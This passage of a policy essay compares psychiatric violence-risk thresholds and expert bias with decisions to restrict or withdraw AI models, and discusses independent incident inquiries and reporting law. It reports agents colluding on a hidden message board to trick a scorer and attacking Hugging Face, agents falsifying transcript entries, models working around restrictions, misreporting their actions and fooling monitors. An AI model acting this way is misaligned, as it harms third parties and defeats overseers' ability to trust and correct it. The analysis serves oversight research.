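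In his 1995 essay, Mossman separated how well clinicians judge risk from how much risk they accept before acting. A clinician who hospitalises 75 harmless patients for every violent one may judge risk as well as a clinician who hospitalises seven harmless patients for every violent one, but worry more about attacks.

### Working out a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a system will do serious harm if nobody intervenes. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm (restricting a harmless system) and *M* the loss from a miss (leaving a harmful one alone). We assume for now that the restriction always works.

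1. If the decision-maker restricts the system, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*, because the restriction is a mistake only if the system is harmless.
2. If the decision-maker leaves it alone, the expected loss is *pM*.
3. Restricting is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

> *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to an assault or a week in hospital.

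Each measure is justified above a different probability of harm. Suppose failing to act on a dangerous system causes a loss of 1,000 units, while acting unnecessarily causes a loss of 1 unit for live monitoring, 20 for cutting off internet access, and 250 for withdrawing the system. Monitoring is then worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.1%, cutting off internet access above about 2%, and withdrawal above 20%. An estimate of 4% would justify either of the first two measures but not withdrawal.

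To compare the harm of a false alarm with that of a miss for psychiatric patients, Mossman proposed asking people to imagine choosing between a few days of involuntary hospitalisation and some chance of a violent attack. Someone who finds it hard to choose when the chance of attack is 1% thinks a false alarm is about a hundredth as bad as a miss, so their threshold is about 1%. Mossman assumed the public's answer would almost certainly lie between 0.1% and 10%. But when he and a colleague surveyed college students, 28% said they would rather face a man with a knife than spend three days in hospital against their will, which would put their threshold above 50%.

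Monahan suggested in 1977 that it might be better to commit ten harmless people for three days than to let one person go free and kill someone. That ratio implies committing a person whose chance of killing someone is above about 9%. Mossman suspected that most readers would commit more than ten people to prevent a murder, but he pointed out that many assaults do little physical harm.

Judges decide whether a person is dangerous enough to be committed. *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (Monahan and Silver, 2003) was the first study to ask them about their thresholds. The 26 judges surveyed saw the five risk groups from the MacArthur study and said which level of risk would justify short-term commitment as a danger to others. Their answers varied greatly, but as a group they chose the level at which a person has a 26% chance of committing a violent act.

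By the formula, a 26% threshold implies that a miss is slightly less than three times as bad as a false alarm (0.74/0.26), far below the ratio of 100 that Mossman used as his central guess. The survey's design may explain some of the gap, since judges could choose only among five groups and may have had a somewhat lower threshold in mind. They were also considering violence in general, most of which is much less serious than murder.

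Legislators sometimes set the threshold themselves. According to *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (Skeem, 2020), Virginia's law on sexually violent predators names the instrument assessors must use and the score a person must reach before commitment proceedings can continue. A fixed score is predictable and hard to change under pressure, but setting one in law also locks in the instrument's errors. A similar law for AI would soon be out of date, because a score that was informative for one generation of models might be much less so for the next.

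Estimates for AI systems are often wide ranges. If an assessor can only place the probability between 1% and 20%, a 5% threshold doesn't settle the matter. *The Classification of Violence Risk* describes a tool whose designers handled a similar problem by using two cut-offs, one for high risk and one for low, and accepting that some people would fall between them. A developer could likewise withdraw a system above the upper cut-off, clear it below the lower one, and restrict it temporarily in between while running more tests. A week's pause needs less evidence than a withdrawal because it is far less disruptive.

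### How many people to detain

Researchers also describe the trade-off by the number needed to detain, which is how many people flagged as dangerous a court would have to lock up to prevent one of them from offending. If detention always works, this number is 1 divided by the share of alarms that are true (the positive predictive value). In the review by Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 41% of alarms about violence were true, so the number is about 2.4. National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending* reports that 23% of alarms about sexual offending were true, which makes the number about 4.3.

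The number of people a court must detain to prevent one harmful act rises steeply as the harm becomes rarer. Szmukler and Rose (2013), in *Risk Assessment in Mental Health Care*, consider a test that predicts violence with a sensitivity and specificity of 70%. If 20% of people will be violent, a court would have to detain about three people to prevent one from being violent. At 1%, it would have to detain 43. In England, about one in 10,000 people with psychosis commits a homicide each year, so a court using the same test would have to detain about 4,300 people to prevent one homicide.

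If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, detaining a group is worthwhile only when the number needed to detain, meaning the number of people detained for each violent one, is below 20. That requires more than 5% of the group to be violent. But a group can meet that standard while many of its members do not. At the lowest threshold on Mossman's test, 195 of the 1,195 patients flagged are violent, so the number needed to detain is about six. Yet the patients who only just reach that threshold include 74 harmless people for each violent one. Each has about a 1.3% chance of being violent, far below 5%, so the hospital should let them go.

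A regulator that restricted all of one developer's models because of their average record might restrict some well below the risk threshold. In AISI's tests, the rate of attempted attacks ranged from zero to 60% across Anthropic's models.

### What false alarms cost patients

A harmless patient loses their liberty when doctors detain them. Mossman adds that the stigma can damage a career or a marriage, and that antipsychotic drugs can cause lasting involuntary movements. In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, some patients worried that a false warning of relapse could frighten them into relapsing.

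Szmukler and Rose are more concerned with harm that spreads beyond the people detained. Patients who think their doctors are mainly looking for signs of danger may say less about their thoughts, stop following their treatment or avoid mental health services. Violence risk assessment could therefore drive away some of the patients it is meant to identify.

Clinicians also become defensive. In a 2007 survey by the Royal College of Psychiatrists, 60% of 1,937 respondents agreed that the main purpose of filling in a risk form was to protect the organisation. Slightly under half thought that a form helped a good clinician make better decisions. Szmukler and Rose describe how the worry then spreads to managers, who check clinicians, and to politicians, who check managers. They warn that staff may respond by hiding what they do, so that the organisation knows less than before.

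They also object that the system unfairly burdens people with mental illness, who are harmed by its mistakes while the public gets whatever safety it provides. Many heavy drinkers who become aggressive are at least as dangerous as most psychiatric patients, but nobody routinely assesses them.

### What false alarms cost with AI

False alarms seem less harmful with AI than with people, because no one loses their liberty when a developer withdraws a harmless model. Users still lose whatever the model was doing for them, such as drafting letters or finding security flaws before criminals do. Companies that built products on it must rebuild them, and a delay of a few months could matter a great deal in medical research.

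The safety benefit of a withdrawal also depends on what users switch to. If Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5.1 and customers went back to Mythos 5, which attempted attacks 200 times as often in AISI's test, the risk would probably increase. Some customers might switch to a model they can download and run without the developer's filters.

False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that repeated sensational claims about AI behaviour make a later, true claim less credible. Something similar can happen inside a company. Anthropic reported in August that its automated monitors had flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives and left the environments in use for longer than they should have.

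Forced withdrawals could cause a loss of trust among developers similar to the one Szmukler and Rose describe. Anthropic found its security incidents by searching its own records. If disclosing such incidents always led to a forced withdrawal, other developers would have a strong reason not to search theirs.

Some philosophers think AI systems could have interests of their own, in which case restricting or deleting a harmless one might wrong the system as well as its users. Nobody knows how much this possibility should count, but it is another reason to store a withdrawn model's weights instead of deleting them.

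### What misses cost across many copies

A psychiatrist who wrongly releases one patient has made one mistake about one person. A developer that wrongly clears a model has made the same mistake about every copy, so it should compare the cost of a restriction with all the harm it expects over the period. A measure that stops only a share *e* of that harm is worth its cost when:

> *e* × expected number of harmful events × cost of each > cost of the measure

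The agent in the earlier example broke into about three outside systems a day, or 270 over 90 days. If each break-in costs its victims $100,000, the total is $27 million. The table compares four responses using invented costs. The last column adds a one-in-10,000 chance that any given break-in causes a $10 billion disaster. We assume that the filter stops none of these disasters because they look unlike anything its designers had seen.

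| Response | Cost to users | Total cost, ordinary break-ins | Total cost, disasters included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave it running | $0 | $27 million | $297 million |
| Add a filter that blocks 90% of break-ins | $5 million | $8 million | $278 million |
| Cut off internet access, which stops 99% | $60 million | $60 million | $63 million |
| Withdraw it | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |

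The filter is the best choice if only ordinary break-ins are possible. Once disasters are also possible, cutting off internet access is best, even though the chance of a disaster over the 90 days is only about 2.7%. Withdrawal is never the best option here, but it would be if no partial measure reliably stopped the disasters. A developer considering withdrawal should therefore first check how its other safeguards perform in the worst cases.

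If the true chance is one in 100,000 rather than one in 10,000, the filter is the best choice again, and no developer has enough data to tell those two figures apart. Money is also a poor measure of some losses, such as deaths.

Public anger may count as a further harm. Szmukler and Rose compare two imaginary train crashes that each kill 15 people. In one, a car swerves to avoid a deer and ends up on the railway; in the other, the track is faulty. The second causes outrage and probably an inquiry, because somebody seems to be to blame. People may likewise judge a break-in by an AI agent more harshly than the same loss from an accident. A democratic government could reasonably give that some weight, but should do so openly, by changing *M* rather than exaggerating *p*.

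### The case against deciding by prediction

Some psychiatrists think this approach is a mistake when the harm is rare. Their best evidence comes from research on suicide. *Suicide risk assessment* (June 2026) describes a review of 37 studies that sorted psychiatric patients into high-risk and low-risk groups. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. The labels were informative, but about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the patients who did had been in the low-risk group.

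Either label can harm patients, because clinicians may postpone trauma treatment or restrict movements for those labelled high-risk, and may give little or no follow-up care to those labelled low-risk. In 2022 England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) therefore told clinicians not to use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. The 2026 paper still relies on this guidance and reports that international guidelines increasingly take a similar line.

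*Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) proposes giving every patient a good standard of care instead. Anthropic has adopted a similar approach for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Whatever a model's record, testers should by default keep it off the internet, check that each exercise has a solution, state what the model may access, and monitor it live. These precautions would probably have prevented most of the 2026 incidents without anyone having to predict which model would misbehave.

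Another proposal is to respond to what is already happening. A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain acts without first calculating the chance of a heart attack. *Suicide risk assessment* applies this precautionary principle to suicidal thoughts, arguing that a plausible and serious threat can justify action even when nobody can quantify it. Similarly, if an AI agent is creating fake identities, its developer could stop the agent without first estimating how often it will do so in future.

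But neither proposal can replace a threshold. Some measures are too expensive to apply to everyone, and a hospital with 20 beds has to choose which patients get one. The precautionary principle doesn't specify how much to give up to avoid a plausible and serious threat, and almost any capable agent poses one. *Suicide risk assessment* itself acknowledges that an approach based on patients' needs has no explicit rule for when to take preventive action.

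The suicide evidence also applies better to some decisions than to others. Offering care to all suicidal patients makes sense because most can benefit from it, whether or not they would have died. Detaining a patient or withdrawing a model is harder to justify if there turns out to have been no danger.

### Using an assessment to choose safeguards

Supporters of structured assessment can reply that its main purpose is to guide how risk is managed. If a man is violent when drunk, treating his drinking may help whether his risk is 10% or 30%. Likewise, the less disruptive steps in the plan for Mythos 5, such as limiting it to approved websites, make sense at almost any plausible level of risk, so the exact estimate matters mainly for more disruptive measures.

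Trials give this reply mixed support. In Switzerland, Christoph Abderhalden and colleagues reported in 2008 that acute psychiatric wards had fewer severe attacks when nurses used a short structured checklist on new patients. In the Netherlands, Nadine Troquete and colleagues reported in 2013 that forensic outpatients did not offend less when their case managers used a structured tool to plan their care. Coid, Kallis and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients*, wrote that there was no current evidence that structured professional judgment could prevent violence. They suggest that the method's designers chose factors that predict violence, when they needed factors that cause it.

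*Suicide risk assessment* describes a review of trials of cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment. Only the therapies that began by asking patients to tell the story of their crisis reduced suicide attempts, though other differences between the therapies may explain some of this result. A related approach, in which patient and clinician work out together what is driving the crisis, reduces suicidal thoughts, but researchers have not yet shown that it prevents attempts.

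AI developers can test a safeguard within days by running the same scenarios with and without it, as Souly and colleagues did with their added sentence about scope. Such tests can show which safeguards to try first, though a safeguard that works in a simulation may be less effective in real use. An assessment that identifies what triggers an AI system's harmful behaviour is therefore more likely to be useful than one that only ranks how dangerous the system is.

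### Three decisions in the autumn of 2026

In September, OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

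A complete halt was easier to justify for GPT-6.1 Astra than for a model already in use, because no customers depended on it and customers could keep using older models. They went without a model that was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks unaided, but only briefly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Partial measures were also less attractive, because asking users to approve risky steps works poorly if the model misreports what it has done.

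In October, Anthropic took the narrower step of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended access even though it judged the impact minimal.

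This restriction didn't directly harm customers, so the threshold for imposing it should be low. It also covered every model, so Anthropic didn't have to decide which ones were dangerous. The main drawback is lost information. An evaluation without the live internet is less realistic, and models may be more likely to recognise it as a test. If the suspension lasts, Anthropic may find it harder to learn how Claude treats real websites.

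In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from these events. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

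In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That makes a complete ban hard to defend, because some passengers would go back to human drivers and more people might get hurt. But the average is weak evidence of how the cars handle a closed freeway, where a mistake at high speed could kill someone. Restricting the cars only where they had failed fits both the overall record and these incidents, even though nobody had been hurt.

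AI agents have no comparable record. Developers can count runs, but a run, unlike a mile, has no fixed length. They also lack a human benchmark, because nobody has measured how often a contractor with the same task and access would break into someone else's computer. Without those figures, a regulator can't tell whether withdrawing an agent would make people safer. Developers could start building such a record by counting the hours agents spend online with the power to change outside systems, and the attempts that filters block.

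A temporary restriction also needs an end date or a condition for lifting it. When Mossman wrote, Ohio required a hearing within five court days of detaining a patient. Anthropic set conditions when it paused its riskier training environments in August. It restarted most of them within weeks, but kept some paused until a person had reviewed them and others until an improved monitor was ready.

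## Who should judge, and what access do they need?

In 2026, developers usually judged for themselves whether they had met the conditions for lifting a restriction, or invited outsiders to judge on the developers' terms. Research on expert witnesses gives reason to worry about both arrangements, because experts' ratings tend to shift towards whoever hires them.

### Experts and the side that hires them

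For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the files of the same four offenders. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. Each expert met briefly with a lawyer before scoring the files.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was on the Psychopathy Checklist, where the two groups' average scores for one offender were about 0.85 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give that offender a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.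 The gaps were smaller on the Static-99R, a risk formula for sexual offenders, because its items, such as age and earlier convictions, require less judgment.

In a real trial, lawyers can pick experts who already agree with them. That can't explain these gaps, because the experts were randomly assigned to sides. They also had little at stake beyond the fee for a short job.

People who build an instrument have a stake in it too. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, a 2013 analysis by Singh, Grann and Fazel of 83 studies and 30,165 people, found that designers reported about twice the accuracy that independent researchers did. Accuracy here is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a high-risk rating for people who were later violent with the odds for people who were not. It was 6.2 in the designers' studies and 3.1 in the others. By a standard conversion, those figures correspond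 to AUCs of roughly 0.76 and 0.67, so the gap is smaller than "twice" suggests. Some of the gap may not be bias, since designers probably train their raters better.

AI developers have both kinds of interest. They built the model, often built the test, and employ the people who interpret the result. Their findings can still have value. Anthropic's change of diagnosis in September, for example, went against its own interest. Outsiders also face pressure, in the other direction. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, and donors who pay for research into catastrophic AI risk may expect it to find evidence of it.

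A fairly cheap precaution is to have a second team rate the same transcripts without knowing which company made the model or who is paying. The team might still recognise the model from its style, but Murrie's experiment suggests that hiding who is paying would help even then.

### Judging after the harm

Inquiries held after a disaster are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to see it as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and telling some of them how the events ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

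Knowing the outcome also affects how harshly experts judge a decision. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings for appropriate care was 31 percentage points lower when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one.

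Investigators who start from a break-in and work backwards will nearly always find warning signs in the transcript. To forecast harm from those signs, they also need to know how often the same signs appear in runs that end harmlessly. They could give reviewers transcripts that stop before the outcome, including some from harmless runs, and ask how likely serious harm is in each. Hiding the outcome would also guard against leniency when nothing bad happened. For example, Mythos 5's malicious package apparently reached only security companies, but the model had not arranged that.

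### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July was the most serious incident of 2026 to receive an outside inquiry. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An estimated 30 to 40% of the targets could not be broken into that way, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended.

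OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, but some, mostly those with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate, and one set up a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Most of this effort went into finding a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them.

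About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. The attack was unnecessary for their purpose. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never implemented that check.

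Around 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. At least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

The incident shows a limit of testing agents one at a time. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others, and the group reached milestones that the investigators doubt a single agent of similar ability could have reached. An assessor who measured how often a lone agent breaks out and multiplied that rate by the number of agents would have missed this.

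### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. They pointed out gaps in the data in their draft reports, and OpenAI had them back for two more days on two occasions in August. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

The extra visits made a large difference. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit they received nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They then learned that a recurring word in the messages, which they had taken for the name of a phase in a shared project, was the name of an agent, usually the one that had organised much of the work.

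They also checked whether the larger set was reasonably complete by picking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though they could see only a little over 90% of it because parts of some transcripts were missing. Other outside teams could use the same check whenever a developer chooses which records to hand over. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, in small tests that were easy to spot.

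OpenAI defined the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of it. The agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were also out of scope.

The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away even from its own staff, so they could not resample 95% of the agents. Their account of the agents' motives therefore rests mainly on what the agents wrote, the same kind of evidence Anthropic had relied on for the diagnosis it later withdrew. Storing the model's weights allows later comparisons only if somebody can eventually use them.

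Following METR's standard policy, the investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They needed the models because the transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If each transcript had two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read all 1,300.

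GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading instead, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol's agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had to defer to them on much of it. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. In one case its write-up didn't make clear that an agent had done something plainly malicious and deceptive. A second review, also by an AI agent, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators noticed no lies, but said they couldn't rule them out.

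Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's excuses until Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcripts. An inquiry could do the same. It could also have models from several developers review the same transcripts, and include some where people already know what happened, without identifying them, to measure how much each reviewer misses.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important, and they reported that it had removed nothing important beyond the omissions marked in the text. One marked omission concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model, which is directly relevant to why the agents behaved as they did. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version,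 so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others.

### Was it independent?

Some critics argued online that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite the same people next time. Others thought the team was too small and the questions too narrow. Some objected to using a participant in the attack to analyse it, because that method would fail if the models really were conspiring, which was the most important case to detect. Several of these critics still praised the investigators for what they had achieved under the terms they were given.

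The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, wrote that their work depends on good relations with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in the future. They acknowledged that this had affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their conclusions. They said the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", though they were less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones they could investigate by hand.

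The critics are right to question METR's independence. Refusing a fee removes only one way a developer can influence an assessor, and METR may care more about future access than about money. But the report was unflattering to OpenAI, and it disclosed its terms in enough detail for readers to discount its findings where they see fit. For anyone who wants a forecast, the report's narrow scope is a more serious weakness than METR's limited independence.

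One critic wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The Board has a legal right to the wreckage and records and doesn't need the airline's permission. It still needs the manufacturer's engineers, so it lets companies help gather facts but doesn't let them help write the analysis. That division would suit AI incidents too, because only the developer's staff may know how to interpret some of the records.

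### What METR asked for

METR proposed a fuller kind of inquiry on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR said companies should log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The table compares the proposal with the inquiry at OpenAI.

| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face inquiry |
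| --- | --- |
| *Questions* | |
| Which models were involved, and under what conditions? | Covered |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Covered, from transcripts |
| Did agents deceive people or collude? | Covered |
| Which safeguards were active? | Partly; their effectiveness was out of scope |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope |
| Did training cause the behaviour? | Out of scope |
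| Would the planned fixes address the cause? | Out of scope |
| *Access* | |
| Running every model involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Most of the relevant transcripts |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Not part of the inquiry |

The inquiry covered most of the questions about what had happened but almost none about what might happen next, and it did not ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. At OpenAI's request, it added a seventh question, which was whether the exercise had contributed to the behaviour. The question was fair, and the answer was yes, but of the possible causes, this one implicates the model least.

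METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner. That seems sensible as long as the full investigation still happens. METR also wants the most thorough inquiries to include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and train the model again to see whether the behaviour changes. Such tests could be expensive for a large model, though Anthropic has done something similar by finishing Mythos 5's training in two different ways.

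If time or money allows only one item on the access list, it should probably be the ability to run the model. Reruns overturned two of Anthropic's early conclusions, and they don't require access to the training data or permission to quote confidential reasoning.

### Terms of access in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could run Mythos 5 again in the situation where the incident happened, so we learn much more about propensity from its study than from the Hugging Face inquiry. Anthropic also published a study of the incident. AISI could run OpenAI's models through the same situations as Anthropic's, while Anthropic could search its own training records. They had opposite interests, since AISI had designed the flawed test and Anthropic had built the model. Yet AISI admitted that its design had contributed, and Anthropic reported its model's bad behaviour in detail. An account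 that two organisations with opposite interests agree on deserves more trust than an account from either one alone.

In October METR got much deeper access at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the team equipment and a place to work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like" and says the aim is for outsiders to understand the company's systems about as well as the company does. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) points out that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the team's conclusions. Under the older terms, Anthropic could have blocked METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was still covered by those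 terms when it came out five days after the announcement.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets out the terms.

| Arrangement | What outsiders could examine | Control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
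| Hugging Face inquiry, August | Transcripts, messages and staff, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| AISI's study of Mythos 5, October | Its own test records, and the model itself | AISI and Anthropic each published their findings |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Much of what an employee can | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November | Whatever the agreed scope covers | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

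The new terms at Anthropic were tested soon after, in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the gaps.

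Removing the veto therefore protects the assessor's conclusion more than the reader's ability to check it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had argued in September that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Auditors, in Cotra's view, need settled methods and clear claims to check, and research on loss of control has neither. A field at that stage needs many people to see the evidence and argue about it. Psychiatry's record supports Cotra, since researchers learned how poor the early predictions were only because courts and hospitals let them examine the files. One compromise would be to show the redacted evidence to a second outside team, which could say publicly whether it reached the same conclusion.

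Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators need deeper access inside companies. It says that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo had already begun preparing to be an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from the idea. The argument is still sound, because the research model was never intended for release and testing at release would not have covered it.

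Working inside a company also carries a risk that assessors will come to favor it. The experts in Murrie's study shifted toward the lawyer's side after one short meeting, and embedded assessors will spend months sharing an office with the people they assess. To reduce this risk, companies could rotate the assessors or have the assessors' colleagues outside the company review their conclusions.

Who should pay the evaluators is harder to settle. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, a consulting company, would also evaluate Anthropic's models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic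 says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so $200 million a year would not make it dependent in the ordinary sense. But Murrie's experts did not depend on their fee either. A fund that all developers pay into, with someone other than the developers choosing the assessor, would remove the most obvious problem.

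Evaluators also need skill as well as access. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a full investigation of the company's four security incidents. Anthropic was gathering records for METR in August, but METR's *Updates* listed no report on the incidents by late November. The list is incomplete (it leaves out the Hugging Face inquiry, for example), so a report may still exist. For now, almost all public information about three of the most closely studied incidents comes from the company whose models caused them.

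### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must report a serious incident to a national authority once it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. The provider must then investigate, which includes assessing the incident's risks and taking corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later efforts to find the causes.

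Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028, so a provider has to check which date applies to its product.

Article 55 is more relevant to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which both companies signed, adds deadlines and calls for a root cause analysis. It is less clear how far these duties apply to a research model that a company never puts on the market.

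California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that developers use only internally. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

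Most incidents qualify under SB 53 only if someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk has materialised, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, because the agents were trying to fool OpenAI's scorer and the test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. But a lawyer could argue that an automated scorer is not a control and that the agents were not trying to deceive people.

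Most of these deadlines run from the day a developer finds out about the incident. A company that takes a week to notice what its agents are doing gets an extra week to report it, which slightly rewards poor monitoring.

Neither law requires an independent assessment of future risk, and a developer can meet every deadline in both without anyone estimating how likely the system is to cause a similar incident. SB 53 requires a description of the incident. It separately requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but an incident doesn't trigger these. Article 73 does require a risk assessment after an incident, but the provider carries it out, and the article doesn't specify a period, a probability or a method.

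## How should a verdict about future risk be worded?

Neither law prescribes how to express a risk, so developers and outside assessors choose their own words. In experiments on violence risk, clinicians have made different decisions about the same patient when researchers changed only the wording of the estimate.

### One risk, two decisions

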